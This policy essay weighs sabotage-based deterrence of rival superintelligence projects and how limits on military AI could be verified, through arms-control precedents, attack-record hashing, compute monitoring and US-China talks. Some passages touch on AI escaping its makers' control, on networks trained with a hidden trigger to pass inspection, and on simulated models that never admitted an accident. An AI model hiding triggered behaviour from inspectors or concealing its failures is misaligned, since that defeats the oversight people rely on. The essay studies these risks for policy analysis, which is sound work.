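The two sides also disagree about how long a rival would have to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Abecassis notes that others find a much faster transition plausible. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. These proponents hope that threats of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs something like inspections to know when its threat applies. The state could instead threaten unrelated targets until its rival let inspectors in, but that would closely resemble blackmail.

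### Could sabotage stop a programme?

Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could restore an earlier saved version. Destroying hardware through a cyberattack is harder. Abecassis points out that even Stuxnet, the attack on Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI hardware varies more and belongs to many organisations, some of which could switch off the power once they noticed an attack.

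Wildeford and Delaney add that a country can rebuild data centres, move training elsewhere, spread it across many sites or put it underground. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr made a related objection in a 2025 commentary. Mazarr restates it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

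That objection applies most strongly to attempts to destroy a whole national AI industry. An attacker trying to slow one leading project would need to hit far fewer targets. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a rival's programme. A state that expects attacks has to spend money and effort on protection, leaving less for research, and it may avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack.

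Whether a delay helps depends on which country it slows. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. If sabotage halved the speed of American progress and left China's unchanged, China would catch up in a year. If each country halved the other's speed, China would not catch up, and would reach each American milestone twelve months after the United States instead of six. Abecassis reports that tabletop exercises about superintelligence have commonly led to this second situation, in which both sides covertly sabotage each other and AI development continues more slowly. He has not seen an exercise in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped development. These exercises are a small sample, and they reflect what players and organisers believe rather than what real attacks would do.

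A lagging state may do better to steal its rival's AI model than to destroy it. Wildeford and Delaney think that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, since a model is a set of files. A reader defending MAIM commented on their article that theft is arguably also sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft is less likely to start a war than a missile strike. But it would spread a dangerous model instead of stopping it, so it would not help against an AI that nobody can control.

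### Who would carry out the threat?

The threat of retaliation could deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same threat to show that vague red lines work. If it has helped protect the American power grid, it might also protect American data centres, and then China could not credibly threaten to attack them.

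Secret attacks would reduce this risk. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on identifying the attacker, because a company that expects its training run to fail has less reason to start it. That is true when the aim is to make a project fail. But they also want early attacks to signal that a line has been crossed, and a government cannot respond to a signal if it does not know who sent it. It may blame the wrong country, or assume that its own engineers made a mistake.

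Governments would also have to change their view of what counts as aggression. At present, they treat training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp the stakes, and argue that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression. Mazarr sees little sign of this. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest.

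### Would the threat change a government's mind?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also point out that a government loses its project whether it obeys the threat or ignores it and is sabotaged. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the government may as well continue and risk sabotage.

Suppose a government values winning the race at 10 and a halt by both sides at 0. If it races and sabotage stops it, it loses the project and suffers a further loss *k* from wasted money, damage and any wider attack. If *s* is the chance that sabotage succeeds, racing is worth 10(1 − *s*) − *ks*. The threat therefore deters only if *s* is greater than 10/(10 + *k*).

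Now suppose that the government also fears that its rival will secretly continue, and expects to lose 5 on average if it has no project of its own. It suffers this loss whether it stops voluntarily or sabotage stops it, so the threat must now overcome a gap of 15 instead of 10:

| Extra cost of being sabotaged (*k*) | Success rate needed if both sides would halt | Success rate needed if the rival might cheat |
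|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 91% | 94% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% |
| 40 | 20% | 27% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a choice that Abecassis describes. A state can threaten to make its rival's project fail (deterrence by denial) or to make the rival suffer for trying (deterrence by punishment). Denial is usually less provocative, but if it threatens little extra harm, it works only when sabotage is almost certain to succeed. If sabotage is unreliable, the state has to threaten much greater harm, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and such threats are the most likely to lead to war.

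A cautious government might stop at a lower success rate than the table suggests, because leaders often dislike risking a huge investment. Abecassis accepts this but thinks fear could have the opposite effect, since a leader who believes that losing the race means subjugation may take risks that would otherwise seem absurd.

### A hair trigger?

The RAND critics worry most about stability. Each government would have to watch the other's AI development for signs of a danger that nobody can define, knowing that it might be too late to act once the signs were clear. They warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before an attack could prevent the attack altogether. This gives the leading state a reason to hurry and its rival a reason to strike early.

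Mazarr also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Wohlstetter and Schelling wanted forces that could survive a first strike, whereas MAIM requires each state to leave its AI projects open to one. The parallel with vulnerable nuclear forces is imperfect, because a country that loses its data centres can still retaliate with nuclear weapons and does not have to use the data centres before it loses them. The parallel is much closer if the data centres also support air defence or nuclear warning.

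Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would carry these dangers, and that states would have poor information and reasons to attack each other whether or not anyone had written about MAIM. They think agreed steps of escalation, regular talks and inspections would make this situation safer. They also describe MAIM as a way to gain some years until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement, a more modest aim than the kind of lasting peace credited to nuclear weapons.

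The reply is persuasive if governments would attack each other's AI projects anyway. If they would not, as Mazarr's reading of current attitudes suggests, then announcing threats and preparing attacks could create the danger that MAIM is supposed to manage. Talks and inspections would be useful in either case and do not require a threat of attack, but Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that states would accept them without that pressure.

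### When would a state attack?

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. States struck the nuclear programmes of Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025 for this reason, but none of those countries had nuclear weapons. The United States did not attack Soviet nuclear facilities while it had a monopoly on the bomb in the late 1940s, and it considered attacking China's programme in the early 1960s but did not.

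*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions that make preventive attacks more or less likely and applies them to AGI. They judge the risk of war to be low in absolute terms. They also think a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting it.

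This second finding fits poorly with MAIM, which mostly assumes that a lagging state would attack the leader. A state that already had AGI would know that the technology worked, whereas a lagging state would have to risk nuclear war on the basis of a forecast. The leader might also have better cyber weapons and less fear of retaliation. A rival's threat to sabotage its AI projects would do little to restrain it, since it would already have built AGI.

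Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, interprets the RAND research to mean that the AI race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI, which gives advisers a reason to keep quiet about it. But uninformed leaders might suddenly discover the stakes during a crisis. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be especially likely to risk nuclear war if a rival's AI were evidently improving itself very quickly, which is roughly when MAIM's proponents want states to act.

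A war might also start without an attack on a data centre. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race could make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

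Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* starts from much the same premise as MAIM but concludes that a state racing to build superintelligence for the sake of security makes itself less secure. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this, the losing side in a race has a strong reason to attack. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, Katzke and Futerman consider such a race even more dangerous to international stability than the nuclear one, partly because it could also undermine liberal democracy.

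Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two powers face a problem of trust, as in the assurance game, where a threat is useful only if it makes mutual restraint more believable. RAND's mathematical model of the race gives a less hopeful result, that incentives favour racing until the rivals have some way to coordinate. The two conclusions are compatible, because joint racing is also a stable outcome of an assurance game.

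### Riding out the transition

Some of MAIM's critics would make AI projects harder to attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to strike each other's AI programmes. Each would also monitor the other closely, avoid falling far behind, and disperse and protect its data centres, power supplies and other critical systems. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly draw on what kept the nuclear rivalry stable and want an AI industry that can survive an attack and keep advancing.

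Mazarr's plan depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive unevenly, through many small advances, so that no country gains everything at once. Hendrycks and Khoja think a sudden leap is possible. If they are right, a rival would see a hidden and heavily protected project as a bid for dominance, and might attack before the protection was complete. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to another problem. Once states have protected their AI projects against covert sabotage, the only threats left are of physical attack, the most dangerous kind.

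Resilience also does not help with an AI that escapes its makers' control. A government that had promised never to attack a rival's data centres could not use force to stop a reckless project, and better protection would make that project harder to shut down from outside. Abecassis would therefore draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, before anyone has built a dangerous system. Crossing that line would be easier to detect from a distance. But the line would fall within an ordinary industry, and a government would have to threaten force over factories and computers that had not yet harmed or endangered anyone.

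## Could limits on military AI be verified?

Abecassis wants to draw a red line at chip factories and data centres because a rival could see from a distance when a country crossed it. Agreements to limit military AI also depend on rivals being able to detect violations. In the assurance game, a state holds back only if it is confident enough that its rival is doing so too, and promises alone rarely give that confidence. Verification, the methods states use to check each other's compliance, provided that confidence for nuclear missiles, but providing it for software is much harder.

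### Why treaties could count missiles

New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Satellites could photograph the silos, submarines and airfields. Every missile had its own identifying number, and each side notified the other when it moved one. Inspectors could arrive at a base at short notice up to ten times a year, choose a missile and count its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads first, so that inspectors could count them without learning how they were built.

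A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how a detector distinguished them by the neutrons coming from their warheads. Methods like this work because they take physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. The paper finds no comparable method for AI. Some researchers try to predict what a neural network will do by studying its internal workings, but they cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

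Autonomy is also a way of using a weapon, which makes it difficult to count. A drone with a camera, a radio and a processor good enough to recognise a tank could either send a picture to its operator and wait for approval or attack by itself. It looks the same in both modes, and it might use both in a single flight, switching to the second when jamming cuts the radio link. Even if an inspector confirmed that every drone in a warehouse was set to wait for approval, the army could change that overnight by sending them new software. In contrast, cheating on New START by a hundred missiles would have taken years of factory work, with many chances for someone to notice.

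### Why arms control is rare

A state may refuse to admit inspectors even if their methods are reliable. Two rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, yet they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is because inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that they help an enemy attack it, and often no level of inspection does both.

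They test this on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War. They estimate that these rivalries account for almost 40 per cent of all the world's arming in the past two centuries. The clearest case is Iraq, where the organisations that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also protected him. United Nations inspectors investigating the programmes therefore learned about his protection too, and an inspection thorough enough to show that he had no hidden weapons could also have helped someone kill him. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to spy on his security services.

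A rough calculation, with invented numbers and a simpler model than Coe and Vaynman's, shows how the trade-off can rule out an agreement that both sides want. Suppose a state gains 4 by cheating undetected but loses 6 if inspectors catch it. If *m* is the chance of being caught, cheating is no longer worthwhile once *m* is above 40 per cent. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 3 to a state that complies, and that inspections expose secrets, causing harm that rises in proportion to *m*.

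| Cost of the exposed secrets | Chance of detection needed to deter cheating | Highest chance the inspected state would accept | Can they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × *m* | 40% | 60% | Yes |
| 7.5 × *m* | 40% | 40% | Only just |
| 10 × *m* | 40% | 30% | No |

In the last row, both governments prefer the agreement to an arms race and neither plans to cheat, but they still cannot make a deal. A method that detects just as much cheating but reveals less, like the covers on the warheads, would help.

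### Inspecting a drone's control software

Suppose two rivals agree that their armed drones will attack only after a person approves the target. To check this directly, an inspector would ask to read the control software and then confirm that the drones in the field were running the same version.

Inspecting a drone's software would reveal more than the treaty covers, including ways to defeat the drone, whereas counting a missile's warheads does not make the missile easier to shoot down. The inspector would learn how the drone changes radio frequency when an enemy jams it and what it does when it loses satellite navigation. With a copy of the image-recognition network, the inspector's colleagues at home could test thousands of camouflage patterns until they found one that made a tank look like a lorry. This would be much worse than losing the design of a single drone, because the same network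 may run on the whole fleet.

The inspector might still miss cheating. Engineers can train a network to behave normally except when it receives a rare cue, such as a particular radio message, and testers who do not know the cue are unlikely to find it. The army can also install different software after the inspector leaves. In the table's terms, reading the code reveals many secrets and may never reach the 40 per cent.

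A narrower inspection looks more promising. The drone's warhead could have a simple electronic lock that opens only when it receives a coded approval from the control station. Inspectors would examine only the lock, and could detect if it was missing or opened without the code. But they could not tell from the drone whether an officer or a computer had sent the code. To find out, they would also need access to the control station, which contains more secrets than the drone.

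Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, generalise the problem in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They argue that arms control is hardest when outsiders cannot easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is also used throughout much of a country's economy and armed forces. Inspectors then have to look closely to tell the uses apart, and because the technology is so widespread, they also see much else about the economy and armed forces. Military AI seems to meet both conditions.

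### Keeping a record of each attack

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states should prove after an attack that a human had controlled the weapon, instead of opening their weapons to inspection. For each attack, the system would record what the operator saw, what command the operator gave and who was responsible.

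The state would keep this record secret but send a treaty organisation a "hash" of it, a short string of characters computed from the record. If anyone alters even one pixel of the record, it no longer matches the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash alone. If another country later complained that a machine had attacked on its own, the organisation could ask for the record of that attack and check it against the hash it already held.

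Checking records of attacks exposes far fewer secrets than reading the software, because the state reveals only the records it is asked for. Inspectors could also check a random sample. If 5 per cent of a country's attacks lacked human approval, and the records showed it, inspectors who checked 45 attacks at random would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. If the share were 1 per cent, they would have to check 230 for the same chance.

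Human control would be hard to prove from such records, however. A hash proves that nobody has changed a record since the state submitted the hash, but the state could have faked the record before then, with software acting as the operator. It could also leave out an attack. The victim would usually know about the attack and could ask for the missing record, but that is harder in a battle with thousands of drones from several countries. Even a true record of human approval may reflect very little judgement. The Israeli intelligence officers who described spending about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender would still have left valid records of approval.

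The scheme's biggest weakness in reducing the risk of nuclear escalation is that records accumulate only once weapons are being used, and two countries at war are unlikely to hand them over. In peacetime, it cannot show that a fleet of drones would wait for approval on the first day of a war. It seems better suited to war crimes investigations and to disputes over a single clash, where both governments want to show that they did not mean to start a fight.

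### Limiting what outsiders can see

States could limit things that satellites and sensors can observe, instead of trying to check autonomy. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe took this approach by capping the number of tanks, artillery pieces, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, regardless of how commanders intended to use them.

Small drones would be difficult to limit in this way, because Ukraine and Russia use them in enormous numbers and civilian factories can make them. Large uncrewed vehicles would be easier to limit. An underwater drone that could follow a missile submarine across an ocean would need a big hull and a powerful energy source, and a drone that could circle over mobile missile launchers deep inside a country would need long range and probably an airfield. These large drones are also the most likely to make a government fear for its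 nuclear forces. An agreement could cap their number or keep them out of the waters near a rival's submarine bases. The rival could detect some violations with the sensors it already uses to guard those bases, without sending anyone to inspect a warship.

A limit of this kind would also restrict harmless machines. A navy that wanted long-range underwater drones for clearing mines would have to give up some of them or let inspectors see that they were unsuited to following submarines. The limit would not cover software that made existing satellites and crewed ships better at tracking. Still, it has an advantage over a ban on autonomy, because a country with vulnerable missiles cares less about whether a drone is autonomous than about whether it is close to those missiles.

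### Monitoring computing power

Training the most capable AI models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which are made in very few factories and together use as much electricity as a town. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how inspectors could use these facts to monitor training. The chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the network they were training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would check that the fingerprints matched the record, partly by repeating small stretches of the training. Inspectors would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

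Such a system could detect a very large training run that a country had not declared or that exceeded an agreed size limit. It would be much less useful against weapons. The table compares a run of 10^26 calculations, the threshold above which President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report their training runs, with a generous estimate of the calculations needed to train a program that recognises tanks. The figures are based on a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, roughly the rate of a common 2023 AI chip, and draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling.

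| | Very large training run | Tank-recognition program |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations | 10^26 | 10^20 |
| Time on a single chip | About 7,900 years | About 3 days |
| Chips needed to finish in 90 days | About 32,000 | 1 |
| Power | About 45 megawatts | 1.4 kilowatts |

Inspectors could not find a drone software project by looking for large buildings, because the finished program runs on a small board inside the drone that uses no more power than an incandescent light bulb. The Pentagon does use some large models for military planning, such as the version of Claude in Maven, but monitoring would reveal only that a company had trained a large model, not whether the customer was civilian or military.

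Monitoring computing power is therefore much better suited to limiting the race to superintelligence than the automation of ordinary war. It could help with the red lines that MAIM's supporters want, since a government that could see every large training run would have less need for spies. But the limit on the size of training runs would have to fall as developers learned to get more from each calculation.

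Politics is a further obstacle, because chips are already used as leverage in the trade dispute between the United States and China. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department again restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few of the American chips it was still allowed to buy, as it tried to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A register that covered only American-designed chips would miss a growing part of China's supply. China might also suspect that the United States wanted a complete register to know what to restrict next.

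### Agreements that need little verification

Some agreements work without inspectors because each side can see whether the other is keeping them. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other. In May 1967, the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The two navies responded with the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. It required captains to keep a safe distance when watching each other, to use agreed signals, and not to simulate attacks by pointing guns or missiles at the other side's ships. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints.

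The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement did not limit weapons or require either navy to reveal secrets. Captains involved in near collisions saw the violations themselves and usually had photographs of them. In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said incidents were far less frequent than before the agreement. But it could not stop a government that wanted a confrontation. In 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea to contest their right to be there.

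Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021). States would agree on how uncrewed ships and aircraft should behave when they met another country's forces, such as how close they could come and how they should signal a change of course. States might also mark autonomous vehicles so that others could recognise them. An "autonomous incidents agreement" would not depend on inspecting software, because a drone ship that cut across a destroyer's bow would break the rules whether a program or a remote operator was steering it.

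Such an agreement seems more urgent for drones than it was for crewed ships, because a government may think it can treat drones more roughly. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines as its mother ship was about to collect it, and returned it five days later. In RAND's wargame, the Chinese players sank an uncrewed ship and seem to have misjudged how much that would matter. Clear rules about uncrewed vehicles might prevent such misjudgments as well as collisions.

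However, rivals could exploit predictable behaviour. If a navy's drones always turn away at 500 metres, a rival can herd them by steering towards them. Commanders may therefore want to keep their rules secret or write in exceptions for wartime. A government could also blame a deliberate provocation on a software fault, which would be hard to disprove without the kind of inspection the agreement is meant to avoid. The annual meetings would help, because the excuse would stop being believable if the fault happened every month.

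Lonergan classes the new American and Chinese arrangements as confidence-building measures. These are voluntary, non-binding steps that aim to reduce tension and the risk of unintended escalation by making rivals more transparent to each other and helping them communicate. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, for example, European states, the United States and Canada agreed to announce any military exercise of more than 25,000 troops at least three weeks in advance. The announcements did not make armies smaller, but they gave neighbours less reason to mistake an exercise for an invasion and more reason to worry about a large unannounced troop movement.

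Lonergan judges the new measures by this modest standard and thinks both governments have a reason to want them, because both worry about AI's role in decisions about nuclear weapons. China's leaders also see AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's hold on power, which could make them more eager to discuss AI that escapes control than AI that helps armies find targets.

Perry World House thinks it is an exaggeration to say, as many do, that AI changes so quickly that an agreement may be out of date before anyone signs it. It argues that an agreement's relevance depends on how fast armed forces can absorb the technology. They are slow, so an agreement reached now would apply to capabilities that will take years to settle. The institute also sees an unexpected benefit in the role of private companies, because much of what they know about testing AI is already public and so is easier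 to mention in an agreement than a secret military programme. The Pentagon aims to deploy new commercial models within 30 days, which suggests that absorption may be speeding up. But an incidents agreement would govern how a navy fights, and changing that takes much longer than installing a chatbot in an office.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start talks on AI, the first under Trump's administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The Chinese commerce ministry announced that the first session took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trade officials were an odd choice if the aim was to prevent a war, but they had a working relationship and met regularly.

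When Xi visited the White House later that month, the two governments published almost identical texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They established an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and promised another exchange by the end of November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

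Before the next summit, Bessent said that it would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, though that may not count as the promised exchange. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The account mentions no meeting of experts and no progress on the incident channel. It announces a plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", which here seems to mean good relations in general, not the absence of pressure to strike first.

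The next day, Bessent gave a more ambitious version, telling the American broadcaster CNBC that both leaders had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Chinese account contains no such promise. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the promise would work.

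The promise is also easy to keep. An invasion ordered by a general would comply, even if autonomous weapons then chose every target. Verification would hardly matter, because no government is planning to let software start a major war by itself. The promise extends the earlier ones about nuclear launch to conventional war, but it does not limit the faster targeting and automated responses that could make such a war escalate.

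The incident channel could matter more, if it works. A government whose cyber defences had struck back at the wrong network could use it to explain before the other side retaliated. That requires an official on duty who has the authority to speak and whom the other side will believe. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, official statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Either side might also refuse to talk, as China's defence minister did when he declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Payne's simulated crises produced no admission of an accident from any model, and human officials may also hesitate to tell a rival that their systems have failed.

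Analysts disagree about how much to expect from the US-China dialogue. Paul Triolo, who follows China's technology industry, thinks it could become a way to manage crises, with the two governments defining red lines for matters such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and autonomous military escalation. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that too ambitious for the next phase and recommends frequent meetings between technical experts from both governments, with no bargaining over concessions. These meetings seem the better place to start, because negotiators cannot agree on a red line for "autonomous escalation" until their experts agree on how to recognize it.

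Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. In Shenzhen, however, Trump said the United States opposed global rules on AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### Geneva

The main attempt to write global rules for autonomous weapons has taken place in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty restricts weapons such as landmines, and a 1995 protocol to it bans lasers designed to blind people. A group of government experts has been discussing autonomous weapons there since 2017. In 2023 the member states asked the group to draft the elements of an agreement, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United Nations secretary-general urged states to conclude a treaty by 2026, but the convention's review conference that November gave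 the experts two more years and did not open treaty negotiations.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The UN General Assembly votes by majority, and in December 2024 it supported further talks on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. States that want a ban could negotiate one outside the convention, as others did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China, whose autonomous weapons matter most for nuclear war, never joined the landmine treaty.

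The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has no inspectors, so even a binding ban agreed under it might depend on trust. Trust can be enough when few armies want the weapon, as seems to have been the case with blinding lasers. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a more worrying precedent. It also had no inspections, and the Soviet Union, which had helped draft it, secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop the weapons it banned. When other members tried to add inspections in 2001, the United States refused, partly because it feared inspectors would expose secrets of its biological defences and its drug companies.
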